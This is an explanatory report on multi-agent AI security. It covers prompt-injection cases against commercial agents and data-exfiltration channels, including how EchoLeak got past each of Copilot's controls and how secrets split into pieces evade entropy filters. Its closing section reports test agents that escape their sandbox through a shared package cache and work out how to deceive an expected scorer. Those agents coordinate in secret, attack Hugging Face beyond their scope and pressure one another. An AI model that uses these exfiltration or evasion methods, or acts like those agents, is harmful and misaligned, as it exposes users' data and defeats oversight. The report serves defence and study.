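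The four models are now old, so their percentages probably don't apply to current ones. Orchestrators are still commonly designed to act on error reports, since one that ignored them would be of little use.

Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes an attack on an application built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial product. The application was Amazon's own energy-management sample, in which a supervisor directs three specialised agents. Posing as an ordinary user of the chatbot, the researchers asked questions that revealed roughly what each specialist did. They then told the supervisor to forward a message, word for word, to the agent for solar panels. That agent used its ticketing tool to file a fraudulent request for a refund and free credits.

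Unit 42 ran the test with Bedrock's protections off and found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. When the researchers enabled Bedrock's built-in filter for prompt attacks, it stopped all of the attacks they had demonstrated. The test therefore shows what an unprotected supervisor will pass along, but it provides little evidence of how well the filter would stop messages designed to get past it.

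### Do models trust other agents more than people?

Nguyen and colleagues warn of a "peer-trust blind spot", meaning that a model may resist a malicious command from a person but carry it out for another agent. They cite *The Dark Side of LLMs*, a study first released in July 2025 and since revised, which tried three ways of getting agents to install malware on test machines. In the first, the attacker typed the request directly. In the second, the attacker hid it in a document that the agent would later retrieve. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the request to a second agent, which could run commands.

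| Delivery route | Models compromised, first version (17 models) | Models compromised, revised version (18 models) | Individual attempts that succeeded, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed directly | 41.2% | 94.4% | about 74% |
| Hidden in a retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% | about 58% |
| Sent by a peer agent | 82.4% | 100% | about 81% |

Nguyen and colleagues still quote the first version's figures. The revised figures are higher largely because each model received six variants of the malicious request on each route and counted as compromised if any one succeeded. The last column pools all the attempts in the study's detailed tables, and by that count a request from a peer agent worked only about seven percentage points more often than a typed one.

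The models differed more than the average suggests. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to one of the six requests typed by a user but to four of the six from a peer, and Llama 4 went from none to four. Llama 3.3 moved slightly the other way, from six to five. So a few models resisted users well but peers poorly, as the warning describes.

It is unclear whether trust caused the pattern, because the tests differed in more than the source of the request. The receiving agent's standing instructions included the sentence "You are invoked by other agents to complete specific operations." They also told it to work securely and didn't order it to obey every request, but they presented requests from other agents as its job. The agent in the direct test was told only that users' requests might contain commands.

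The wording differed too. The typed requests used odd spellings and demanded immediate action, or told the model to ignore what it knew. In the printed example of the multi-agent attack, the first agent passed on only the bare command. A model might well find that less suspicious, whoever sent it.

The receiving agent also had a tool that could run any command in a terminal. The researchers repeated the attacks on three models with a tool limited to `ping`, which checks whether another computer can be reached. Typed requests and poisoned documents still worked, because the models copied a second command into the address field. The request from a peer failed every time because the receiving model kept only the address, so in this arrangement the extra agent made the system safer. When the tool was a file-search program with an option to start other programs, the peer's request succeeded again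 on all three models.

Other experiments don't support a general preference for peers either. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions along with answers attributed to friends, experts or other language models. Answers attributed to human experts swayed the models more than those attributed to other models. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports no consistent preference between human experts and algorithms. Answering a question is very different from running a command, but if models simply deferred to other models, these experiments should have shown some sign of it.

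### What newer models resist and what they accept

Recent models are much better than earlier ones at ignoring planted commands, including in multi-agent systems. Peters-Gill and colleagues split the tools of an existing prompt-injection benchmark among specialised agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attacks per model. Without added defences, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5.

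A low attack success rate doesn't always mean good judgement. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell for 2.1% of the attacks, but it also completed only 27.8% of the harmless tasks, so it may often have been too weak to finish what the attacker wanted. The attacks were also fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against reading GPT-5.5's rate of zero as immunity, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every frontier model tested.

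Wang and Mannby tested a different problem, false information, by planting forged records among genuine files and asking agents questions that the files could answer. They used Claude Code, with Claude Opus 5 in charge, and Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the forgeries contained two clues: the forged record was dated before the one it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. The table shows how many of 180 answers the forgery changed from right to wrong.

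| Product and forgery | Main model reads the files | Weaker model reads and reports | Equally strong model reads and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, note signed by a "senior archivist" | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, note signed by a "senior archivist" | 0 | 44 | 1 |

The weaker models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Errors arose when a less careful model read the evidence and a more careful one saw only its report. Delegating to an equally strong reader caused almost no errors, and neither product made any when the files contained no forgery. Companies have a reason to build systems this way, because the weaker model can cost a tenth as much per token.

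Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. Their results for the archivist's note roughly fit that conclusion, since Haiku 4.5 was fooled 22 times working alone and the combined system was fooled 20 times. But with five forged documents, Haiku 4.5 alone was fooled 136 times and the combined system 75 times, so Opus 5 was catching some of the errors.

Part of the cause may be that the reports left out information. When Opus 5 read the five forged documents itself, it pointed out the missing reference line in all 180 trials, but Haiku 4.5's reports mentioned it in only 96. Lost information can't be the full explanation, because Opus 5 still accepted the false answer 21 times when the report mentioned the missing line. The same loss of information also didn't predict errors with the archivist's note. Opus 5 checked less after delegating, averaging 3.2 rounds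 of tool calls instead of 6.3. Wang and Mannby offer this reduced checking as a possible explanation, but they haven't tested it.

They also kept the wording of a false report constant and changed only how it arrived. Models accepted it in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it came back as the result of a sub-agent's work, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came as a message from a peer. The second sample is small, but the difference suggests that models are more likely to believe a report they commissioned than one a peer sends them. When a peer in a simulated test only asserted the wrong answer, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never adopted it. A forged document changed their answers in 91% and 100% of cases, respectively.

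Careful reading can expose a forgery only if the forgery contains clues. When Wang and Mannby removed both clues from a forged correction notice, Opus 5 accepted it 175 times out of 180 on its own and 173 times through Haiku 4.5. The thief's invoice also lacks such clues, so replacing the reader agent with a stronger model wouldn't reveal that the account ending in 8852 belongs to a thief, though it would help against a clumsy fake.

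### From self-spreading prompts to spreading errors

A planted message can also instruct each agent that reads it to copy the message into whatever it sends next. Two 2024 projects made this idea well known. Morris II spread a self-copying prompt through a simulated company email system where every mailbox had an AI assistant, and Prompt Infection did the same among agents working on a shared task. According to Triedman and colleagues, Prompt Infection led GPT-4o systems to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time, while Morris II's success depended on the model and on how the assistants retrieved old emails.

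*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which one doctored image, given to a single agent, spread to more than a million others. According to the survey, the attacker in such experiments never needs access to the channels between agents, because the first compromised agent reaches the rest through its normal outputs.

These attacks work only if each new agent obeys the planted text, and current models seldom obey crude versions of it. Wang and Mannby found that an explicit instruction addressed to automated readers failed in every setting where they tried it. A false statement can spread without any agent obeying an instruction, because if one agent believes it and writes it into a report, the next agent may repeat it as part of its job.

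In one experiment, an attacker argued with a worker agent, which then sent its conclusion to an aggregator, an agent that combines other agents' findings. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 5, served as the aggregator. They made no errors in 780 trials with an honest worker's report, but when the attacker had fooled the worker, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 trials. The aggregators had only the worker's report to go on, so this result is less damning than it looks. When they also received the original record, none of them made a mistake.

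### The arithmetic of spread

How far a harmful message is likely to travel depends on the probability *p* that an agent receiving it accepts it and passes it on, and on the number *k* of agents that each compromised agent sends it to. On average, each compromised agent compromises *k* × *p* others.

Suppose each compromised agent messages three others (*k* = 3) and each message has a 60% chance of compromising its recipient (*p* = 0.6), values chosen only for illustration. One compromised agent then leads to an average of 1.8 new ones in the first round, 3.24 in the second and about 10.5 in the fourth. Yet the chance that the message survives any particular chain of four hops is only 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The attack still spreads because there are 81 possible four-hop chains, and 13% of 81 is about 10.5. A tester who follows one chain will usually see the attack die out, even in a system where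 it would spread widely.

The threshold is *k* × *p* = 1. Below it, outbreaks shrink on average and eventually end. With three recipients per agent, *p* would have to fall below one third. With one recipient, a message can still pass from agent to agent, but the number of copies can't grow. Even above the threshold, some outbreaks end early by chance, a little under 10% of them with the values here.

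The 13% figure assumes that the hops are independent, meaning that one agent's acceptance doesn't make the next one's more or less likely. Agents in the same system often run the same model with similar instructions, so this assumption is doubtful. In the extreme case, they all react to a given message in the same way. It then gets through all four hops 60% of the time and fails at the first hop 40% of the time. The average number of agents compromised in the first round is still 1.8, but the actual number is always three or zero.

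Agents can also become more likely to accept a planted message as it is passed along, because the first agent sees a suspicious email while the second sees a tidy report from the first. Wang and Mannby's aggregators repeated a fooled worker's error about 99% of the time. If the first hop succeeds 60% of the time and each later hop succeeds 99% of the time, the message survives four hops in about 58% of cases. The figure is lower in real systems because agents paraphrase, which can remove a planted instruction, and because one agent that checks the original record can end the chain.

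The simple model also assumes an endless supply of new agents, whereas the accounts-payable system has three. A falsehood could still keep spreading there through the shared memory. Every later run that looks up Halden Paper will read the planner's note that the supplier uses the account ending in 8852, so the note has no fixed number of recipients.

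## How data leaves without anyone noticing

The notes and messages that spread errors between agents also carry confidential data, such as prices, account numbers and the names of other suppliers. Stealthy egress occurs when data leaves a system and neither the user nor the usual monitoring detects it. An agent that is allowed to read the purchase ledger and contact outside services already has every permission it needs to send the ledger out.

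Users see little of this because the final answer is only the last thing the model writes. Suppose the accounts-payable planner also had a tool for opening web pages and used it to look up a supplier's new office address. If text on the supplier's site led the planner to open a second page, with ledger figures included in the URL, the planner could still report the office address correctly. The second request would show up in a network log, but the planner need not mention it in its answer, so a reviewer who reads only the answers would find nothing wrong.

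### Ways out

A web address can carry data as well as a location. The server receives the whole address, including any text added to the end, so an agent that can choose which page to open can also send text to whoever runs that page. Even if the server replies with an error message, it has already received the data.

Images and link previews can send data out without a tool call. Many chat applications display images inside an answer, and the browser fetches each image as soon as the answer appears. If the model writes an image address that contains data, the user's browser sends that data to the server at that address. Some messaging programs also fetch linked pages to build previews, which can send data out in the same way.

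The request that carries data out can come from the AI provider's servers instead of the user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Hidden text in an email led the research agent to search the user's inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The agent ran on the provider's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring of its own machines might have recorded nothing.

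Data can also leave through permitted services. A company may restrict its agents to approved sites, but many of those store or forward whatever anyone sends them. Data-loss prevention tools, which search outgoing traffic for sensitive patterns, don't help much against this. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) points out that a hijacked agent may use a legitimate encrypted service, and that the useful question is whether the agent should have been reading or sending anything at that moment.

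Ordinary business fields, such as the memo in the `pay` call, are even harder to police. Suppose someone at Halden Paper wants to know what the company pays competing suppliers, and adds a line to an invoice requesting a "reconciliation code" made up of recent prices. If the reader passes the request on and the planner complies, the prices leave in the memo. The payee, account and amount are all correct, the only outside service involved is the company's own bank, and the digits look like an invoice reference.

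### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw they called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's email, files and chats. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents. The email's text then led Copilot to write the most sensitive item it could find into the address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the data as part of the request.

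The researchers got past each of the several controls Microsoft had in place, as Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

| Control | Purpose | How EchoLeak got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection classifier | Keep planted instructions from the model | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an assistant |
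| Link removal | Delete links to outside sites from answers | The answer used a less common notation for links, which the filter did not recognise |
| List of permitted image sources | Stop the browser loading images from unknown sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched the attacker's address on the browser's behalf |
| Source references | Show which documents an answer drew on | The email asked the reader not to mention it, "for compliance" |

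The researchers also repeated their instructions under many headings, from staff induction to leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve the email for a wide range of questions.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report no evidence that anyone exploited it. They also call it the first known case of a prompt injection taking data from a production AI system. That claim seems too broad, because Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists similar leaks in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and other products going back to April 2023. Copilot itself had an earlier leak. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), researchers hid inbox data as invisible characters in a link, and Microsoft fixed the problem in July 2024. Unlike EchoLeak, that attack required the user to click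 the link.

### Cases from 2026

Vendors have since closed many of these channels, but researchers have kept finding new ones. In January 2026, Willison reported an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork limited its outgoing traffic to a list of approved sites, which included Anthropic's own service for developers. Planted instructions gave the agent the key to an attacker's account on that service, and the agent uploaded the user's files to it. The limit didn't stop the upload because the site was approved, even though the account belonged to the attacker.

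In a case from May, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without asking for approval. Those emails could contain images hosted on outside servers, which the user's mail program requested when the user opened the message. The image addresses could include download links for the user's files that worked without a login, so the requests could send those links to the outside servers.

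Claude's page-fetching tool had a stricter design. It opened only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened, so the model couldn't compose an address with data in it. In July, Willison described how Ayush Paul had got around this with a site that asked the assistant to identify its user by following links one letter at a time. Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links inside fetched pages.

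The September case, SalesBleed, affected Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product for managing customer records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, an outsider could put instructions into a public enquiry form, and an agent that later processed the enquiry would send out company names and deal sizes. The data left through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up a site's numerical address. A lookup for a name goes to a server run by that name's owner, so data placed in the name reaches the owner even if no page loads. Salesforce fixed the flaw on 18 August. SalesBleed evaded a list of trusted addresses, a control Salesforce had introduced after a 2025 leak that began with the same kind of form.

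All four were demonstrations by researchers, which is why SC Media describes the threat as still mostly theoretical. However, it cites a study of archived web pages in which Google counted 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. The lack of known victims is weak reassurance, since a company that lost data this way might never find out.

### The Silent Egress experiment

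*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent leaks data while giving the user a harmless answer. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The system fetched the page and added its title, description and text to the context window, which also held a secret, such as the key to an online service. The page contained an instruction, presented as a routine connection check, to send the secret to the attacker's server.

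The researchers put the instruction in the page title, the page description, the body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the researchers requested the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in total. The agent used Qwen2.5 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters that runs on an ordinary computer.

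A request reached the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88.1%. In 95% of those, the answer gave no sign of the request. Lan and colleagues also ran the agent 120 times on harmless pages, and it never contacted the attacker's server.

The control runs confirm that the planted text caused the leaks, but that zero doesn't show that a company could spot leaks by watching network traffic. The harmless pages contained no instruction to contact the attacker's server, so the agent had no reason to contact it and probably no way of knowing its address. A working agent also makes many legitimate requests, and a monitor would have to tell leaks apart from them.

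The setup also helped the attacker. The secret was already in the context window, so the agent didn't have to find it, and the standing instructions contained little besides the format for tool calls. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, but also call their success rates a lower bound because they used simple attacks. Both points are fair, so the 88.1% can't be treated as either a lower or an upper bound.

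The rate is probably far lower for current products. Willison reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's automatic mode. He would like more independent confirmation, and the attempts came from a fixed set of 72 scenarios. *Silent Egress* still applies to stronger models in that the answer and the tool calls are separate outputs, so checking one reveals little about the other.

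### What the defences stopped

Lan and colleagues then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, in which the instruction was in the body of the page and the secret was sent whole. They tested each defence in 30 runs.

| Defence | Runs with an attempt | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
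| Delimiters marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened system prompt and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Rules against suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |

The first defences in the table use the prompt to discourage the model from sending the secret, and they mostly failed. The 66.7% comes from 30 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 81%, and adding delimiters to the hardened prompt may have made no difference. With the domain allowlist, the agent still tried to send the secret every time, but ordinary software blocked every request because the attacker's domain wasn't on the list.

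That result depends on the attacker using an obviously foreign domain, which Lan and colleagues chose deliberately. EchoLeak and the attack on Claude Cowork both sent data through permitted sites, so a domain allowlist would have let both through. The rules against suspicious addresses also had an easy test, because they block any address path containing the word "collect" and the researchers' sample attack used that word.

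The results for the keyword and entropy filters are puzzling because a filter that inspects a finished request shouldn't change how often the model writes one, yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% and to zero. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when an entropy filter is active, but they didn't test this, and their description of the filter doesn't indicate that the model was told about it. They explain the keyword filter's result by saying that the model sometimes disguised the secret, but a disguised secret would have passed the filter, and the last column would not be zero. Some other difference between the test conditions seems a more likely explanation.

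### A secret in pieces

An entropy filter looks for values that seem random, as keys and passwords usually do. It calculates the Shannon entropy of a value's characters:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the value made up of the *i*-th distinct character. A value that repeats one character has an entropy of 0 bits per character, and entropy rises as the characters become more varied. The filter in *Silent Egress* blocked values in web addresses if they were longer than 10 characters and had more than 4 bits of entropy per character.

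Lan and colleagues illustrate the divided attack with a made-up key, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, sent in pieces such as `SECR` and `ET_A`. Each piece has four different characters, so its entropy is H = 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits, the maximum for four characters. That is below both of the filter's thresholds, and a keyword filter searching for "secret" would not match either piece.

The filter is weaker than this example suggests. A value of *n* characters can score at most log₂ *n* bits, so no value shorter than 17 characters can exceed 4 bits, whether or not it is split. The whole example key has 20 characters but scores only 3.85 because some of them repeat. Hexadecimal keys use 16 symbols, so they can't exceed 4 bits at any length. Account numbers written in digits can't exceed log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so the planner could send out a complete list of them without triggering the filter.

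Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a filter strict enough to catch the pieces would block almost every payment. The memo "Invoice 4471", for example, scores 3.42 bits, well above any four-character piece of a secret. To catch a divided secret, a monitor has to look at the requests together or at where their contents came from.

Dividing the secret makes the attack fail more often, because the model has to follow more complicated instructions. In the paper's detailed results, at least one request reached the attacker in 238 of 240 runs when the agent sent the secret whole, and in 185 of 240 when it sent pieces. Lan and colleagues define a "completion rate" as the share of runs in which all the pieces arrive, but they don't report a value for it, so it's unclear how often the attacker could have reassembled the secret.

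Another measure, Leak@k, is the share of runs in which sensitive data appears anywhere in the first *k* requests, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1. For divided secrets, however, the paper reports a Leak@1 of 26.3% and a Leak@3 of 15.8%. Either at least one figure is wrong or the researchers didn't follow their own definition. They also never tested the divided attack against the filters, so the claim that it evades them is based only on the arithmetic.

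Paul's attack on Claude is better evidence that dividing the data works in a real product. Each time the assistant followed one of 26 letter links, its choice could reveal up to log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. To a filter checking each choice separately, this would have looked like a visitor opening a page in an alphabetical directory.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison calls the combination behind these leaks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three, so removing any one prevents the theft. Willison thinks the outgoing channel is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests but doesn't stop planted instructions from reaching the model.

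Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have "no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's version because it includes actions, such as payments, that can do harm without revealing anything. An agent that needs all three properties requires supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The rule also allows an agent to change which properties it has over time. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then switch permanently to internal systems with outside communication turned off.

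Meta describes the rule as a supplement to ordinary security practice and notes that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading it. It doesn't address what counts as untrustworthy input when agents receive messages from each other.

In the accounts-payable system, the reader processes strangers' emails (A) and has access to a private mailbox (B). The planner reads the ledger (B) and writes to shared memory (C). The payment agent uses the bank account (B) and makes payments (C). Each agent appears to comply because it has only two of the properties, but the system as a whole has all three. This count assumes that messages from other agents are trustworthy. If the reader's summary counts as untrustworthy because it is based on a stranger's email, the planner breaks the rule, as does the payment agent that acts on the planner's orders.

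### How compliant agents leak together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves Reid and colleagues' warning that safe agents can form an unsafe system. Its example has two agents, each with one of the two capabilities needed for a forbidden result. The paper calls this counterexample intentionally minimal, and the proof doesn't show how often such combinations occur. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by treating a system of agents as one bigger agent, which also suggests applying the Rule of Two to the whole chain as a remedy.

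*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a chain of this kind, in which an orchestrator directed a database agent and a notification agent. The database agent could read a public table, where an attacker had planted instructions, and a private table of employees' social security numbers, but it couldn't contact anyone outside. The notification agent could send emails but couldn't access the database. Access controls worked as intended, so an attacker who used the system directly could not see the private table.

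The attack therefore depended on an authorised user. When that user asked a harmless question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent read the planted text and fetched the private numbers. Its reply led the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker. The researchers ran 3,000 attacks on each of five models, half of them written with knowledge of the database's structure. The table gives the average number of questions per leak, with the range across three database sizes.

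| Model | Attacker knows the database layout | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database, otherwise no leaks | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably leak less often, but even a low rate can matter. Naik and colleagues estimate that at one leak per 500 questions, a company of 100 people could lose data within five days. If each person asks one question a day, the chance of at least one leak in that time is about 63%. The estimate also assumes that every question leads the database agent to the planted text, which would be unusual in a large database.

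Claude Sonnet 4's record held only when it ran every agent. When it orchestrated agents running GPT-4.1-mini, it leaked data once every 6 to 16 questions, because GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction and the suspicious wording never reached the orchestrator. Sonnet 4 also leaked, at worst once in 78 questions, in a variant where the instruction was to copy the private numbers into the public table. Naik and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that its training had made it wary of unfamiliar email addresses.

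Confidential data can also pass from agent to agent with no attacker involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent receiving a free-text message can't tell which details the sender meant to include and which it should have removed. A fixed message format reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports a leak rate of 68.8% for messages between agents and 27.2% for final outputs, and concludes that checking only outputs misses 41.7% of violations. That figure is almost exactly the difference between the two rates, so it may be a share of all cases rather than of violations. If so, the share of violations missed would be higher. Data in an internal message has not yet left the company, but it may have reached an agent that can send it out.

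Several agents can also split a secret and each send out part of it. In the accounts-payable system, one price could leave in a payment memo, another in a reply to a supplier and a third in a request to an outside currency service. If each agent had its own monitor, each monitor would record only one unremarkable number. Lan and colleagues tested only a single agent, so their results don't show how often this would succeed.

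If the accounts-payable system is treated as one agent, it has all three of Meta's properties and so needs supervision. Having a person approve each payment would meet that requirement, but the approver would naturally check the payee, the account and the amount. To prevent a leak, they would also have to ask why a memo to Halden Paper contains a number that doesn't appear on the company's invoice.

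## Why incidents are hard to reconstruct

When a multi-agent system does something harmful, an investigator has to establish what happened, which agent did it, which input caused it and who authorised the agent to act. The agent, the source of the input and the party that gave the authority can all be different. In the case of the thief's invoice, the payment agent sent the money, an email from outside the company supplied the account number, and the company had authorised the agent to pay suppliers. A log that recorded only the payment and the token would show a valid transaction.

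The company may not start investigating for weeks. Its ledger lists invoice 4471 as paid, so the first sign of trouble would probably be a call from Halden Paper asking for its money.

### Tracing one payment back to an email

The investigator starts from the bank statement and works backwards.

| Question | Record needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the money go? | The `pay` call as the bank received it, with all four values and the reference | The bank |
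| Which agent made the call? | A log entry naming the agent and the run, as well as the token | The company |
| Which message ordered the payment? | The planner's message, with an identifier that also appears on the call | The company |
| Where did the planner get the account number? | Everything in the planner's context window at that moment | The company, and perhaps the AI provider |
| Where did the reader get it? | The full result of `open_mail`, with the email's identifier | The company |
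| Who sent the email? | Delivery records, and the login history of Halden Paper's mailbox | The company's and Halden Paper's email providers |
| Who allowed the payment? | The approved order, the token's limits, and the setting that let the planner order payments without a person | The company |

A single missing record can prevent an investigator from tracing an incident to its cause. Without the planner's message, for example, the investigator would know that the payment agent paid the account ending in 8852, but not whether the agent had received that number or generated it itself.

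A second payment a month later would be harder to trace, because the planner could have taken the account number from its own note in shared memory rather than from an email. Unless the memory store records which run saved the note, investigators could trace the number only to what looks like the company's own data.

An investigator can match an account number in an email to the one in a tool call, but a planted instruction leaves weaker evidence. The planner's context window might contain a suspicious email, a supplier's note and an ambiguous rule from the developer, any of which could have led to the same action. The natural test is to run the agent again without the email and see whether its behavior changes.

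Replays often give different results. The software usually picks each token partly at random, and even with that turned off, small rounding differences on busy servers can change which token it picks when the top candidates are nearly tied. By the time of the investigation, the provider may also have updated the model, and the tools may return different data. If an agent obeys a particular instruction 10% of the time, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that it won't obey in any of ten replays, and the investigator would need 29 replays to bring that chance below 5%. A harmful replay would show that the email could have caused the payment, but not that it did.

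### Where the trail breaks

Companies often give several agents the same credential because it is easier to manage. If the reading, planning and payment agents shared one credential, the bank's log would show that the company's software had made the payment, but not which agent. Separate credentials for each type of agent help, but ten copies of the payment agent running at once might still share one.

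Separate logs are also hard to join. The planner's log might show an order sent at 10:02:14, and the payment agent's log might show a call made at 10:02:16. Those times are enough to match the order to the call if the system makes one payment a day, but not if it makes hundreds an hour and the agents' clocks differ by a few seconds.

The context window is the record an investigator most needs, but it also takes the most storage because each model call includes all the text so far. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, storing every context window in full takes about 2.55 million tokens, compared with 100,000 for the additions alone. Storing only the additions works as long as the scaffolding never removes anything. Many agents shorten their context when it grows too long, and then the investigator can't tell what text the model received unless the log also contains the shortened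 version.

The company may delete its records too soon. If it keeps agent logs for 30 days and Halden Paper chases unpaid invoices after 45, the logs will be gone before anyone asks for them. The bank, the email providers and the company that runs the model may hold other evidence, and each has its own deletion schedule and reasons for not sharing.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

All of these gaps appeared in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

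The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had confined the agents to sandboxes without internet access. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's network that many of the sandboxes shared.

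Some of the tasks were apparently impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents with such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and the package service was one of the few things they could reach.

On 8 July, one agent found that it could create folders in the service's cache and that other agents could read the folder names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. The total is approximate because Wijk and colleagues report about 63,000 text messages in one place, while the categories in one of their tables add up to about 70,000.

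The agents soon worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly, so hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive it. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

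That work led some agents to Hugging Face, where they expected to find other test runs and clues about the scorer. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal files, including more credentials. That afternoon, another agent got the servers to run its commands. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of those active on the board during this period.

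OpenAI found that the agents had run commands on 41 of the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to a group of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack had slowed before Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why.

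### Orders that nobody had authorised

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions limited them to one vulnerability, and many noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. A few held back from particular steps, and one declined to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

The agents received orders from one another. One agent with a large budget, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (Wijk and colleagues had to conceal part of its name), sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that originated with PHASEONE[big]. The agents also developed rules about who owned a shared resource and who could veto an action. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service saw no hold on the board and took that as permission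 to explore what the credentials could reach. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

The system had a delegation chain, but nobody with legitimate authority had started it. An investigator looking into why one of these agents acted might find a clear order from a recognised coordinator, and would have to trace the chain back to discover that the coordinator had appointed itself.

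In some of the messages, agents pressured one another. The group wanted information that an agent could get only by risking its own task, for example by crashing its target program to see what would replace it. Recruiting agents looked for others with little budget left. One recruit promised to run such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that its own task was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. The recruit appears to have gone ahead. Another agent, with a large budget left, hesitated to end its run for an experiment but agreed after others told it to sacrifice itself.

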